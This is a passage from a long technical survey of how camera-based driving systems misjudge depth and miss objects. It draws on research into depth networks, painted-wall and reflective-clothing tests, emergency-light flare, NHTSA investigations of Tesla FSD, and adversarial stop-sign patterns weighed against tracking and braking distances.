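Judging distance from the camera's own movement works least well straight ahead. Suppose a parked lorry at the same distance has a badge level with the camera and 10 centimetres to the right of the camera's path. When the camera advances one metre, the badge moves by about a tenth of a pixel in the image, which is hard to measure. A point exactly on the path doesn't move at all, although the outline of the object around it grows. The stationary car in the example widens from 60 to about 62 pixels over the same metre.

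If the car ahead travels at the same speed as the camera, even that growth disappears, and motion gives no information about the car's distance. This is normal in steady motorway traffic. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, mention parts of a scene that are motionless relative to the camera as one reason why depth estimates from single images still matter.

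### What four networks learned to use

A network that estimates depth from one image learns from examples, rather than a formula, what distance to give each pixel, so researchers have to test which cues it uses. Van Dijk and de Croon tested four such networks on KITTI, a collection of driving footage filmed from a car with a fixed camera. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into others, at apparent distances from one to three times the original.

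In one set of pictures, a more distant car was smaller and nearer the horizon, as it would be on a real road. Three of the four networks estimated its relative distance well, and one overestimated it. In another set, the car moved towards the horizon but stayed the same size, and the networks still got the distance roughly right. When the car shrank but the point where it touched the road stayed in place, none of the networks changed its distance estimate.

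So these networks estimated distance from where an object touches the ground and did not use the size of familiar objects. This was reasonable to learn from KITTI, where the roads are mostly flat and the camera height never changes, but it also made the networks sensitive to the camera's angle. When van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilt of two or three degrees by cropping the pictures higher or lower, all four networks corrected for only part of it, and their estimated distances to obstacles shifted.

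A network that judges distance by where an object touches the ground should be able to place objects it has never seen, and sometimes this worked. The researchers looked more closely at MonoDepth, one of the four networks. It detected triangles pasted into images, including a plain black one, and placed them according to their lowest point. But it missed a fridge and a dog, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood.

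The cause was the object's bottom edge, where it met the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon's earlier preprint of the same title (2019), which covered only MonoDepth, concluded that the network needed a strong edge there. The later paper tested this by varying the edge's brightness and thickness. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10 per cent, measured against the network's own estimate for a complete shape. A white edge didn't work, although it contrasted with the road about as much. When the researchers painted a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, but it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

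Almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath, so MonoDepth had evidently learned to treat a dark band on the road as a sign of an obstacle. It could then use geometry to judge the distance of unfamiliar objects, but only if they also had a dark band beneath them, which a pale crate under an overcast sky might lack.

Colour mattered much less. MonoDepth's average error was 12.4 per cent of the true distance on ordinary pictures, 13.0 per cent on grey ones and 12.8 per cent on pictures with false colours. The error rose to 24.4 per cent when the researchers filled each object with a single flat colour, which removed the light and dark detail inside it. An odd colour on a lorry would probably have had little effect on MonoDepth's distance estimate, but a pattern that hid the lorry's lower edge could have made it much less accurate.

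### Newer depth networks

Those four networks are old, and engineers now build depth networks differently. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), they typically start with a large vision transformer that has already learned general features from images, then train it on large, varied sets of images with known depth.

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats van Dijk and de Croon's tests on DPT, an early transformer of this kind. DPT still used the ground contact but relied on it less than MonoDepth. An object's size improved its estimates but was not enough on its own. Tilting the camera affected its estimates less, and it detected the fridge with or without a shadow. DPT was also trained on far more varied pictures than MonoDepth, including some from many different cameras, so the improvement may come from the data rather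 than the transformer.

Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, tested 20 vision models for six cues that people use to judge distance: height in the image, shadows, overlap, perspective, size and the way texture becomes finer with distance. For each cue, they trained a small network on each model's features to solve a task that required it. The size task, for example, was to identify which of two objects was larger in reality. Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth model, came first overall, but no model did well on all six cues. Such a test can show that a model's features contain the information, but not that the model uses it to judge distance. Still, models that did better on the cues also tended to estimate depth better.

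Nugent and colleagues tested how stable nine recent depth models were when one thing in a scene changed. They generated 38 artificial scenes, altered them in thousands of ways and measured how much each model's error varied. The table shows this variation averaged across the nine models, and a higher number means less stable results.

| What changed | Instability |
|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.18 |
| Material of one object | 0.31 |
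| Bars partly hiding the object | 0.35 |
| Material of everything in the scene | 0.37 |
| Camera rolled to one side | 0.42 |
| Focal length and camera distance together | 0.55 |

The models' results were therefore less consistent with a new surface material than with new lighting, but more consistent than with a change to the camera. The average error was nearly the same for new materials throughout the scene (1.71) as for new lighting (1.72).

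This is only indirect evidence about roads. The objects were chairs, desks, cabinets, fish and cacti. Nugent and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each depth map to fit the object's true depth before measuring the error. A model that got an object's shape right but placed it at twice its real distance would therefore have had a measured error of zero.

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested position directly in a driving simulator. They took a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes from one image, trained it with the camera at car height, and then raised the camera by 0.76 metres, roughly to the height of a lorry's camera. In the worked example, this moves the point where the car touches the ground from 50 to 75 pixels below the horizon. A network that had learned the old camera height would place the car 20 metres away instead of 30.

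The detector's average precision fell from 53.8 to 7.2 out of 100. Given the true distances, it scored 39.0, so distance was the largest single source of error. The 7.2 was low partly because the test was strict, requiring each box to overlap the true one by at least 0.7 in three dimensions. For a car 4 metres long, a perfectly sized box fails if it is about 70 centimetres too near or too far. On average, the detector placed its boxes 63 centimetres too near, a much smaller error than the 10 metres in the simple example.

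The objects in this test kept the same appearance and changed only their place in the image. A car maker that moves a network from a saloon to a pickup has to allow for this shift, either by training it on new data or by giving it the camera's height. Kumar and colleagues did the latter by averaging the learned distance with one from the ground-contact formula, and report that this improved results at unfamiliar camera heights by more than 45 per cent.

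### Flat pictures that look deep

When a realistic painting is on a flat surface, perspective, shading and familiar objects indicate depth, while stereo and motion indicate that the surface is flat. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such pictures to compare methods that estimate depth from one image, a stereo pair or several views. Its test set had 617 frames from 72 real scenes with printed pictures, paintings and video screens, and a laser depth camera measured the true distances. The paper also tested methods on transparent objects, using the Booster dataset.

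The table gives the percentage of pixels where the estimated shift between the two views was wrong by more than two pixels. In the worked example, a two-pixel error would change the car's estimated distance to about 26 or 36 metres.

| Method | Input | Flat pictures and screens | Transparent surfaces | Other surfaces in Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro, rescaled | One image | 45.0 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
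| Depth Anything V2, rescaled | One image | 56.8 | 77.2 | 62.1 |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 52.9 | 73.4 | 47.2 |
| VGGT | Several views | 53.3 | 72.2 | 32.3 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 24.3 | 67.8 | 13.1 |
| MochaStereo | Stereo pair | 25.5 | 66.6 | 12.3 |

"Rescaled" means the researchers used the true distances to correct the overall scale of the single-image estimates. Without this correction, both models were wrong on about 90% of pixels.

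Yao and colleagues conclude that illusions fool all three kinds of method, but their figures show that stereo handled some illusions better than others. On flat pictures, it made fewer than half as many errors as most of the other methods, and RAFT-Stereo was wrong by more than five pixels at only about 3 per cent of pixels. A painting usually has plenty of detail to match between the two cameras' images. Stereo did badly on transparent surfaces, where it may be matching something behind the glass.

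The multi-view results are more surprising, because several views together contain geometric evidence that the surface is flat. DUSt3R and VGGT combine matching between views with learned expectations about scenes, and Yao and colleagues think the expectations outweighed the matching. Adding cameras therefore does not guarantee that a network will use the geometric evidence their views provide. This matters for an end-to-end driving system, where training alone determines how much weight each cue gets.

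Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, point out that Yao and colleagues tested mostly tabletops and indoor walls. Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements, about 80 per cent of them outdoors, and gave each model both the full picture and close crops around the illusion. All the single-image depth models they tested produced depth that wasn't there. In one road scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly estimated that the road was flat from the full picture, but produced solid obstacles from a crop of the painted part. The surroundings evidently helped it interpret the paint, and a car's camera may not see them when a lorry blocks part of the view.

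Training can remove much of this error. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted about 1 per cent of Depth Anything V2's weights using 421 of their scenes and some ordinary street pictures. Their measure of false depth fell from 995 to 59. On Yao and colleagues' flat pictures, the adjusted model was wrong on 26.7 per cent of pixels, close to RAFT-Stereo's error rate, but again only after its output was rescaled to the true distances. A network trained to estimate painted bumps as flat might also estimate real bumps as flat. Tests on standard depth collections showed little general harm, but the researchers did not specifically test potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

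### The painted-wall tests

Street art can make a driving system detect an obstacle on an empty road, and the system could also miss a wall painted to look like a road. Two YouTubers tested such a wall on Teslas in March 2025.

George (2025), in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*, describes the first test, run by former NASA engineer Mark Rober. Rober's team put up a wall painted to match the road, sky and surroundings. A Lexus with lidar stopped in front of it, while a Tesla drove through it without braking. Both vehicles had stopped for a dummy child earlier in the video.

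The Tesla's result is hard to interpret. In an update, George lists problems that The Verge, a technology news site, raised: Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test, Rober used several takes, and Luminar, the lidar company that supplied the Lexus, promoted the video. Critics also objected that Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, instead of Full Self-Driving.

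Kyle Paul then repeated the test on a closed course with FSD switched on throughout, as Dnistran (2025) reports in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*. He first used a Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2. It did not detect the wall on any of several runs. The driver had to brake each time and could not wait to see whether the car would brake at the last moment, because a truck was holding up the wall. Paul next tried a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD version 13. The wall appeared on its screen early, and the Cybertruck stopped by itself on every run.

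One camera-only car can therefore fail to detect a wall that looks like open road while another detects it. The Cybertruck's software must have detected some difference between the wall and a real road in its video. The paint may not have matched the real scene, or the wall's edges may have been visible. Motion could also have helped, because when a car drives one metre forward, a spot 100 pixels from the centre of the image moves by 3.4 pixels if it is on a wall 30 metres away, but by only 1 pixel if it is on a tree 100 metres away.

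The comparison can't show which cue mattered or which of Tesla's changes made the difference. According to Dnistran, the Cybertruck had more detailed cameras and newer software that could process video at full resolution. The Model Y did not have the latest software for its hardware, though Dnistran doubts that this affected the result. The two vehicles also have different shapes, so their cameras sit in different places. To separate these causes, someone would have to change one at a time and drive at the same wall in the same light many more times than either YouTuber did.

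## What happens when real cars meet unfamiliar looks?

### Reflective strips on a test track

Two months before the painted-wall tests, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published a more careful experiment in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the track at right angles, and measured how much each car slowed by itself.

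The test covered pedestrian automatic emergency braking. Earlier IIHS research found that it reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

The dummy wore one of four outfits: a black sweatshirt and trousers, the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or a white sweatshirt and trousers. The strips were arranged much like those on road workers' clothing. They were retroreflective, so they sent light back towards its source and looked very bright from near the headlights. The researchers tested each outfit with no street lighting, with 10 lux on the crossing and with the federally recommended 20 lux. Lux measures how much light falls on a surface.

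The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The table shows the average percentage by which they slowed with their low beams on.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Black with strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda, none | 30 | 0 | 53 | 38 |
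| Mazda, 10 lux | 31 | 0 | 58 | 33 |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84 | 0 | 62 | 32 |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one. In that run, the dummy wore strips under 10 lux, and the car still slowed by more than 80 per cent.

The effect of the strips is the easiest to isolate because the researchers added them to the same black clothes. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84 per cent for plain black, which would bring it from 25 mph down to 4, but it did not slow at all for black with strips. The Honda slowed by 39 per cent for plain black and also did not slow when the strips were added. With no street lighting, the Honda did not slow even for plain black, so the strips could not make its result worse.

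The other outfits affected the two cars differently. Under 10 lux, changing from black to white raised the Honda's average from 9 to 95 per cent but the Mazda's only from 31 to 33. The Mazda braked harder for the reflective jacket than for plain black in the two dimmer conditions, but less hard under 20 lux. The Honda, which had braked little for black, did not brake at all for the jacket. So how well an outfit was detected depended partly on the car, much as the five detectors in the artificial-rain test disagreed about identical pictures.

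Some of these differences may be due to chance. IIHS says it ran multiple trials, but it seems to have tested some combinations only once. The Subaru's average for strips under 10 lux was 82 per cent. If that average included even one complete stop, the figure for the run with the collision would have to be 64 per cent or lower, but IIHS puts it above 80. The Honda's drop from 95 to 62 per cent for white clothing as the light increased may therefore mean little. The zeros for strips are more convincing because they appear for both cars at all three light levels.

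An average also doesn't show how a car behaved in each run. The Honda's 39 per cent could mean that it stopped completely in some runs and didn't brake for the dummy in others, or that it braked too late every time.

IIHS does not know why the strips had this effect. David Kidd, who wrote the study, says that moving strips on the joints help drivers recognise a walking person but probably confused the cars' sensors. Perhaps the camera recorded little of the dummy except bright bars. Traffic cones, posts and barriers carry similar bars, and a network trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes could give such an image a low score for "pedestrian". The strips may also have been bright enough to upset the camera's exposure. Or the network may have detected the dummy, but a later stage of the software did not trigger the brakes. The researchers measured the cars' speed, not the networks' outputs,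 so their results can't separate these explanations.

Detection range was probably not the main difficulty. On a dry road, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 25 mph in about 8 metres, well within the reach of low beams. But more light helped with black clothing. With no street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's average from 0 to 40 per cent and the Mazda's from 30 to 68.

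IIHS's account does not list the cars' sensors. Subaru builds its driver assistance around a stereo pair of cameras, while Honda and Mazda commonly combine a single camera with a forward radar. If the three test cars followed that pattern, the one camera-only car did by far the best, and radar did not make the other two brake for the strips. A radar echo from a pedestrian can be weak, and a system may brake hard only after its camera confirms that the object is a person.

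Stereo vision could explain the Subaru's success, since it measures the distance to a surface without recognising it, and reflective strips have sharp edges that are easy to match between two images. But the Subaru also had different software, training data and braking rules. In an earlier IIHS night-time test with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, it had earned the highest rating, "superior", while the CR-V had earned a lower one, "advanced". The three cars differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, so the test is not evidence that camera-only systems are better or worse at this task.

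The test also doesn't show how common the fault is. It used one dummy, one speed and one crossing path, and road workers' clothing is usually bright orange or yellow, not black. IIHS calls for further research on that clothing. The result isn't a reason to take reflective strips off, because they still help human drivers see people, and emergency braking is only a backup.

### Flashing lights after dark

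Emergency vehicles have flashing lights to make them easier to see, just as road workers wear reflective strips. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) examined whether the lights can also make a detector miss the vehicle. They started with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause, but the technical causes were not public.

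The researchers put blue and red lights on the roof of a white Honda Civic and recorded it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first half and on for the second. The researchers then ran four general-purpose detectors on every frame: YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. All four were trained on MS-COCO, like the detectors in the stop-sign experiments.

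With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD dropped below 0.4 in some frames. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would report the car, miss it, then report it again. Feldman and colleagues named this fluctuation PaniCar.

In their most striking example, from another video taken by the Tesla's camera, SSD gave the car a confidence of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The researchers picked the second frame to illustrate the problem, so it shows how low the confidence could go rather than a typical score.

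The researchers also found good evidence that the flashing caused the detectors' confidence to fluctuate. In recordings of a blue light, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. An optical sensor pointed at the light in a laboratory measured the same rhythm, which was absent when the light was off. The likely mechanism is flare, light that scatters inside the lens and spreads over other parts of the picture. It changed the car's colours in the image, which changed the detector's score.

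At 1.3 flashes a second, the flashes are about 0.77 seconds apart. A car at 108 km/h travels 23 metres in that time, so a detector that finds the parked vehicle only between flashes finds it in bursts many metres apart. Tracking software can use earlier frames to fill gaps in detection, but none of the three widely used trackers that Feldman and colleagues added to Faster R-CNN made up for the lost detections.

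The fluctuation appeared with seven driver-assistance cameras, two from cars and five sold separately, and with a Samsung phone. Its size varied a great deal in tests of two sets of lights, each with seven flashing patterns. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames. With the red and blue set, its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20 per cent of frames. The colour of the light was probably not the reason, because blue, yellow and red lights had similar effects in a separate test. The colour of the car made little difference to the rhythm of the fluctuation.

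Darkness mattered much more. The researchers placed the phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta with flashing lights and made ten recordings as day turned to night. Confidence stayed high in good light, and in the dark when the car's flashing lights were off, but became unstable in the dark when they were on. Even so, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence in complete darkness was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in the brightest conditions. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have kept the Fiesta in every frame but lost the Civic in the Tesla's video.

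Average confidence was highest when the camera was 10 metres away. At 3 metres, the light swamped the picture, and at 30 metres it hid the car, which filled only 0.9 per cent of the frame. The experiment tested no distance beyond 30 metres, which a car at 108 km/h covers in one second, so it leaves out most of the approach, as the stop-sign videos did.

Feldman and colleagues also ran detectors on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles. The share of confidence scores above 0.5 was 51 per cent for YOLOv3, 71 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 47 per cent for SSD. There was no matching footage of the same vehicles with their lights off for comparison, so darkness, distance or video quality may explain some of the low scores.

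An unfamiliar look and missing information probably both contribute to the errors, as on the rainy nights in Virginia. The researchers found that a standard collection of 100,000 driving images lacked flashing emergency lights at night, and strong flare also hides parts of the car from the camera.

The study's largest limitation is that it did not test Tesla's own software. Feldman and colleagues recorded video through a Tesla's camera, but they had no access to that software and ran publicly available detectors on the video instead. They say their findings may not explain the crashes. Unlike these detectors, FSD uses up to thirty seconds of video history, according to Elluswamy, so it might keep track of a vehicle that was clearly visible a moment earlier. Nobody outside Tesla has tested whether it does.

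The 16 crashes are evidence about more than cameras. Feldman and colleagues point out that the radar's failure to detect the parked vehicles also needs explaining. Even if a radar can measure the distance to a fire engine, it does not prevent a crash if the software ignores the measurement.

When the researchers told NHTSA about their results, the regulator replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that adversarial modifications to the environment fell outside its reward programme for reporting security faults. The paper discusses how an attacker could use such lights deliberately, but cars also encounter them on fire engines in ordinary traffic.

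Crashes of this kind still happen. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes one in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. Shortly before midnight, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that the lights or the view contributed. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was active.

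### A white trailer in Florida

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a white trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. Tesla said at the time that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The crash is often the first example people give of a car failing to detect an object because of the object's colour.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. It also blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too heavily on Autopilot. If that is right, a dark trailer might have led to the same crash. The car also had a forward radar, so the crash is not evidence of how a camera-only system behaves.

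### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is currently investigating a camera-only system, Tesla's FSD. The agency opened the first stage of the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3 cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints. When NHTSA closed that stage in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

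Unlike the clothing test, in which the researchers changed the object, these crashes involved a change in the camera's view. A camera facing low sun may record a white patch where the tail lights of the car ahead should be. Fog and dust scatter light between the object and the lens, which makes every edge in the image fainter.

NHTSA's July letter to Tesla defines reduced visibility as airborne matter or light sources that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead, and that the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. A bright light may not count either if the camera can adjust its exposure.

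The agency found two failures that occurred together, the first in perception. In the additional crashes it found in Tesla's records, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This description covers only those crashes, though some accounts apply it to all nine. It doesn't fit the fatal crash well, because the car hit a pedestrian.

If FSD recognised a vehicle and lost track of it a few seconds later, the worsening view explains the loss better than an unfamiliar shape or colour does. Either could explain why FSD never detected a vehicle at all. NHTSA does not say how many crashes involved each kind of failure.

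The software that should detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough also failed. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did not recognise common conditions such as glare, or it alerted the driver only just before impact. At 108 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake. The agency suspects that some drivers did not know that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. In its July letter, the agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

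Tesla began work on a new version of this warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them.

Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If that is right, the cameras had been collecting usable information in glare that the earlier software threw away. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

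The nine crashes among the 2.4 million vehicles that the first stage covered are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how far those cars drove with FSD on in fog or low sun. The count is also probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The findings don't compare these cars with human drivers on the same roads or with similar cars that have radar. They show that the failure happens in ordinary conditions and can kill, but not that it is more frequent than in other systems.

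NHTSA opened the second stage, Engineering Analysis EA26002, on the day it closed the first. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. It also widens the complaint, because the agency now has concerns about both Tesla's original warning software and the updated version.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions. These include the request for speeds, videos and alert times from each crash, which could show whether FSD lost track of a vehicle or never detected it. They also include the questions about photon counting and the "Radar Saves Us" document.

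An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, as Jalopnik notes. By late November 2026, there was no public report that this one had led to a recall or been closed. Digital Trends still described it as an active investigation after the Fairfield crash.

In November 2026, Tesla began giving early users version 15 of FSD, which has upgraded software for interpreting camera images, trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company does not give the starting figure or the driving conditions. All nine crashes in NHTSA's findings happened with earlier versions, and a single overall figure for version 15 would not show how it performs in glare or dust.

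## When does a recognition error become a driving error?

A recognition error in a single frame lasts only a few hundredths of a second and rarely changes what the car does. An error becomes dangerous if it lasts until the car no longer has room to stop, or if a later stage of the software stores it and acts on it.

### Tracking and braking distance

A tracker needs rules for adding and deleting objects. Under a common pair of rules described in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the tracker adds an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and deletes it once the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. Baidu's Apollo adds after four frames and deletes after six. Autoware.AI, another driving system, uses three and five, and one research tracker uses four and forty.

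Suppose a detector misses an object in one frame out of ten, at random. The chance that it misses the next six frames is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so Apollo's tracker will almost certainly keep the object. If the detector misses nine frames out of ten, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, so tracking can't reliably make up for persistent misses.

Waiting longer before deleting an undetected object helps the system keep track of real objects through short gaps in detection. If a flashing light hides a parked car for 0.4 seconds, the detector misses it for eight frames at 20 frames a second. A system that deletes objects after six missed frames would lose the car, while one that waits for forty would keep it. But waiting forty frames would also keep a false object for two seconds after its last detection, and the system might brake for it.

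How much any of this matters depends on the braking distance, which is

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and braking hard at 6 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop. If the detector first finds a stop sign at 45 metres, the car travels another 30 metres before it has to brake. That takes 2.2 seconds, or about 45 frames at 20 frames a second. The car stops in time if the system is tracking the sign when the car reaches the 15-metre point. If the detector first finds the sign at 10 metres, the car overruns the line, however clear the view is by then.

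Higher speed leaves fewer useful frames because the car covers the ground faster and has to brake earlier. At 35 mph there are about 31 frames instead of 45. At 108 km/h the braking distance is 75 metres. In the artificial-rain test in Virginia, the five detectors had average ranges of only 4 to 37 metres for the red car on an unlit rainy night, which is less than that braking distance, so no tracker could make up for the short range at motorway speed.

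### Stop-sign patterns in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether earlier adversarial patterns for stop signs, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4. They then ran the video through four detectors to get a detection rate for each stretch of about 5 metres.

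The driving took place in a simulator, where the car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and ordinary controls for speed and steering. At each distance, the software randomly deleted the stop sign from the car's detections as often as the real detector had missed it on video. The researchers tried five pairings of pattern and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car stopped at the line in every run.

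The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance. For example, one pattern made YOLOv3 miss the sign 53 per cent of the time, averaged over the whole approach. But between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4 per cent of frames. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is less than one in a million.

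The detector, YOLOv2, had a miss rate of 71 per cent with the most effective pattern. But it could not find even the plain sign beyond 20 metres, and averaging the plain sign's results over the same distances gives a miss rate of 66 per cent, so the pattern added very little. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 71 per cent as evidence that a high error rate in one network may have no system-level effect. The principle is sound, but this result is a poor illustration of it.

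Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for how a sign looks from a moving car. At constant speed, a car takes as long to drive from 40 metres away to 20 metres away as it does to cover the last 20 metres. The sign only doubles in apparent size over the first 20 metres of that approach, so it looks small in many of the frames before the braking point. The earlier designs had treated all sizes as equally common and had included distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

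With the new patterns, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70 per cent of runs on average, but the rate varied greatly with speed. Against YOLOv5, the car ran it in 10 per cent of runs at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment to the pattern, but in 80 per cent at 30 mph and 100 per cent at 35 mph.

The reassuring result for the earlier patterns also depended on hard braking. When the researchers limited the car to a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, one of those patterns caused violations in up to half of the runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker's rules. With hard braking, the same pattern caused no violations under any of the three sets of rules. At the gentler rate, the car needs 36 metres to stop, and at that range YOLOv5 missed the altered sign in nearly every frame.

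The result also did not extend to pedestrians. An earlier pattern printed on a T-shirt, designed without a model of the car, led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of simulated runs. The redesign raised this to 82 per cent.

The simulator deleted detections in each frame independently, which may also have made the tracker look better than it would be on a road. Real misses tend to cluster because the angle and light that cause one miss are still there in the next frame. A tracker that can follow an object when a tenth of the frames are missed at scattered points can lose it when the same number are missed in a row.

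### Four production cars on a car-park roof

Road tests of complete products are rarer. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers tested four borrowed or rented cars that read traffic signs and display them to the driver. The researchers don't say which car is which, but all four come from a list of five 2023 and 2024 models: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson.

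The tests used patterns meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign, each computed for a publicly available detector rather than the car's own network. Each car approached the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. A pattern succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. When the signs had no pattern on them, every car displayed them in every run.

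The tests covered 30 combinations of car, type of sign and pattern, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations the pattern never worked. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from one car in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers when researchers tried their patterns on unfamiliar networks. But one of those two successful patterns had worked only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original paper, so a commercial system can also be easier to fool than a research network.

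The researchers also noticed that one of the two cars that read stop signs kept a stop sign on its display until it had driven past the sign. To test whether cars stored signs, the researchers parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the empty spot. In every run, three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for less than three seconds. These three cars had apparently stored the sign's type and position, and cleared them only when they passed the spot.

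| Car | Signs it reads | Combinations in which a pattern hid the sign | Stored the sign for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop, speed limit | 2 of 12 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the patterns so rarely worked. It should make a sign harder to hide, because the car stores the sign after one correct detection. But a pattern fooled only one car, which had such a memory, and every pattern failed on the only car without one. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that a pattern computed for one network had little effect on another, as in the early stop-sign experiments.

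The test has other limitations. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so each system had far more time than usual to detect the sign at least once. A pattern that worked in a fifth of all runs would still fail three times in a row about half the time, so three failures don't prove that a pattern is harmless. The researchers also recorded what the car displayed rather than what it would do at a junction.

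### Every moment or any moment

When a system stores the signs it detects, an error at a single moment is enough to put a false sign on the display, but a real sign stays off the display only if an error occurs at every moment when the system could detect and store it.

Let p be the chance that the system misses the real sign at one moment, q the chance that it detects a false sign at one moment, and n the number of moments. If the moments are independent, then

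chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

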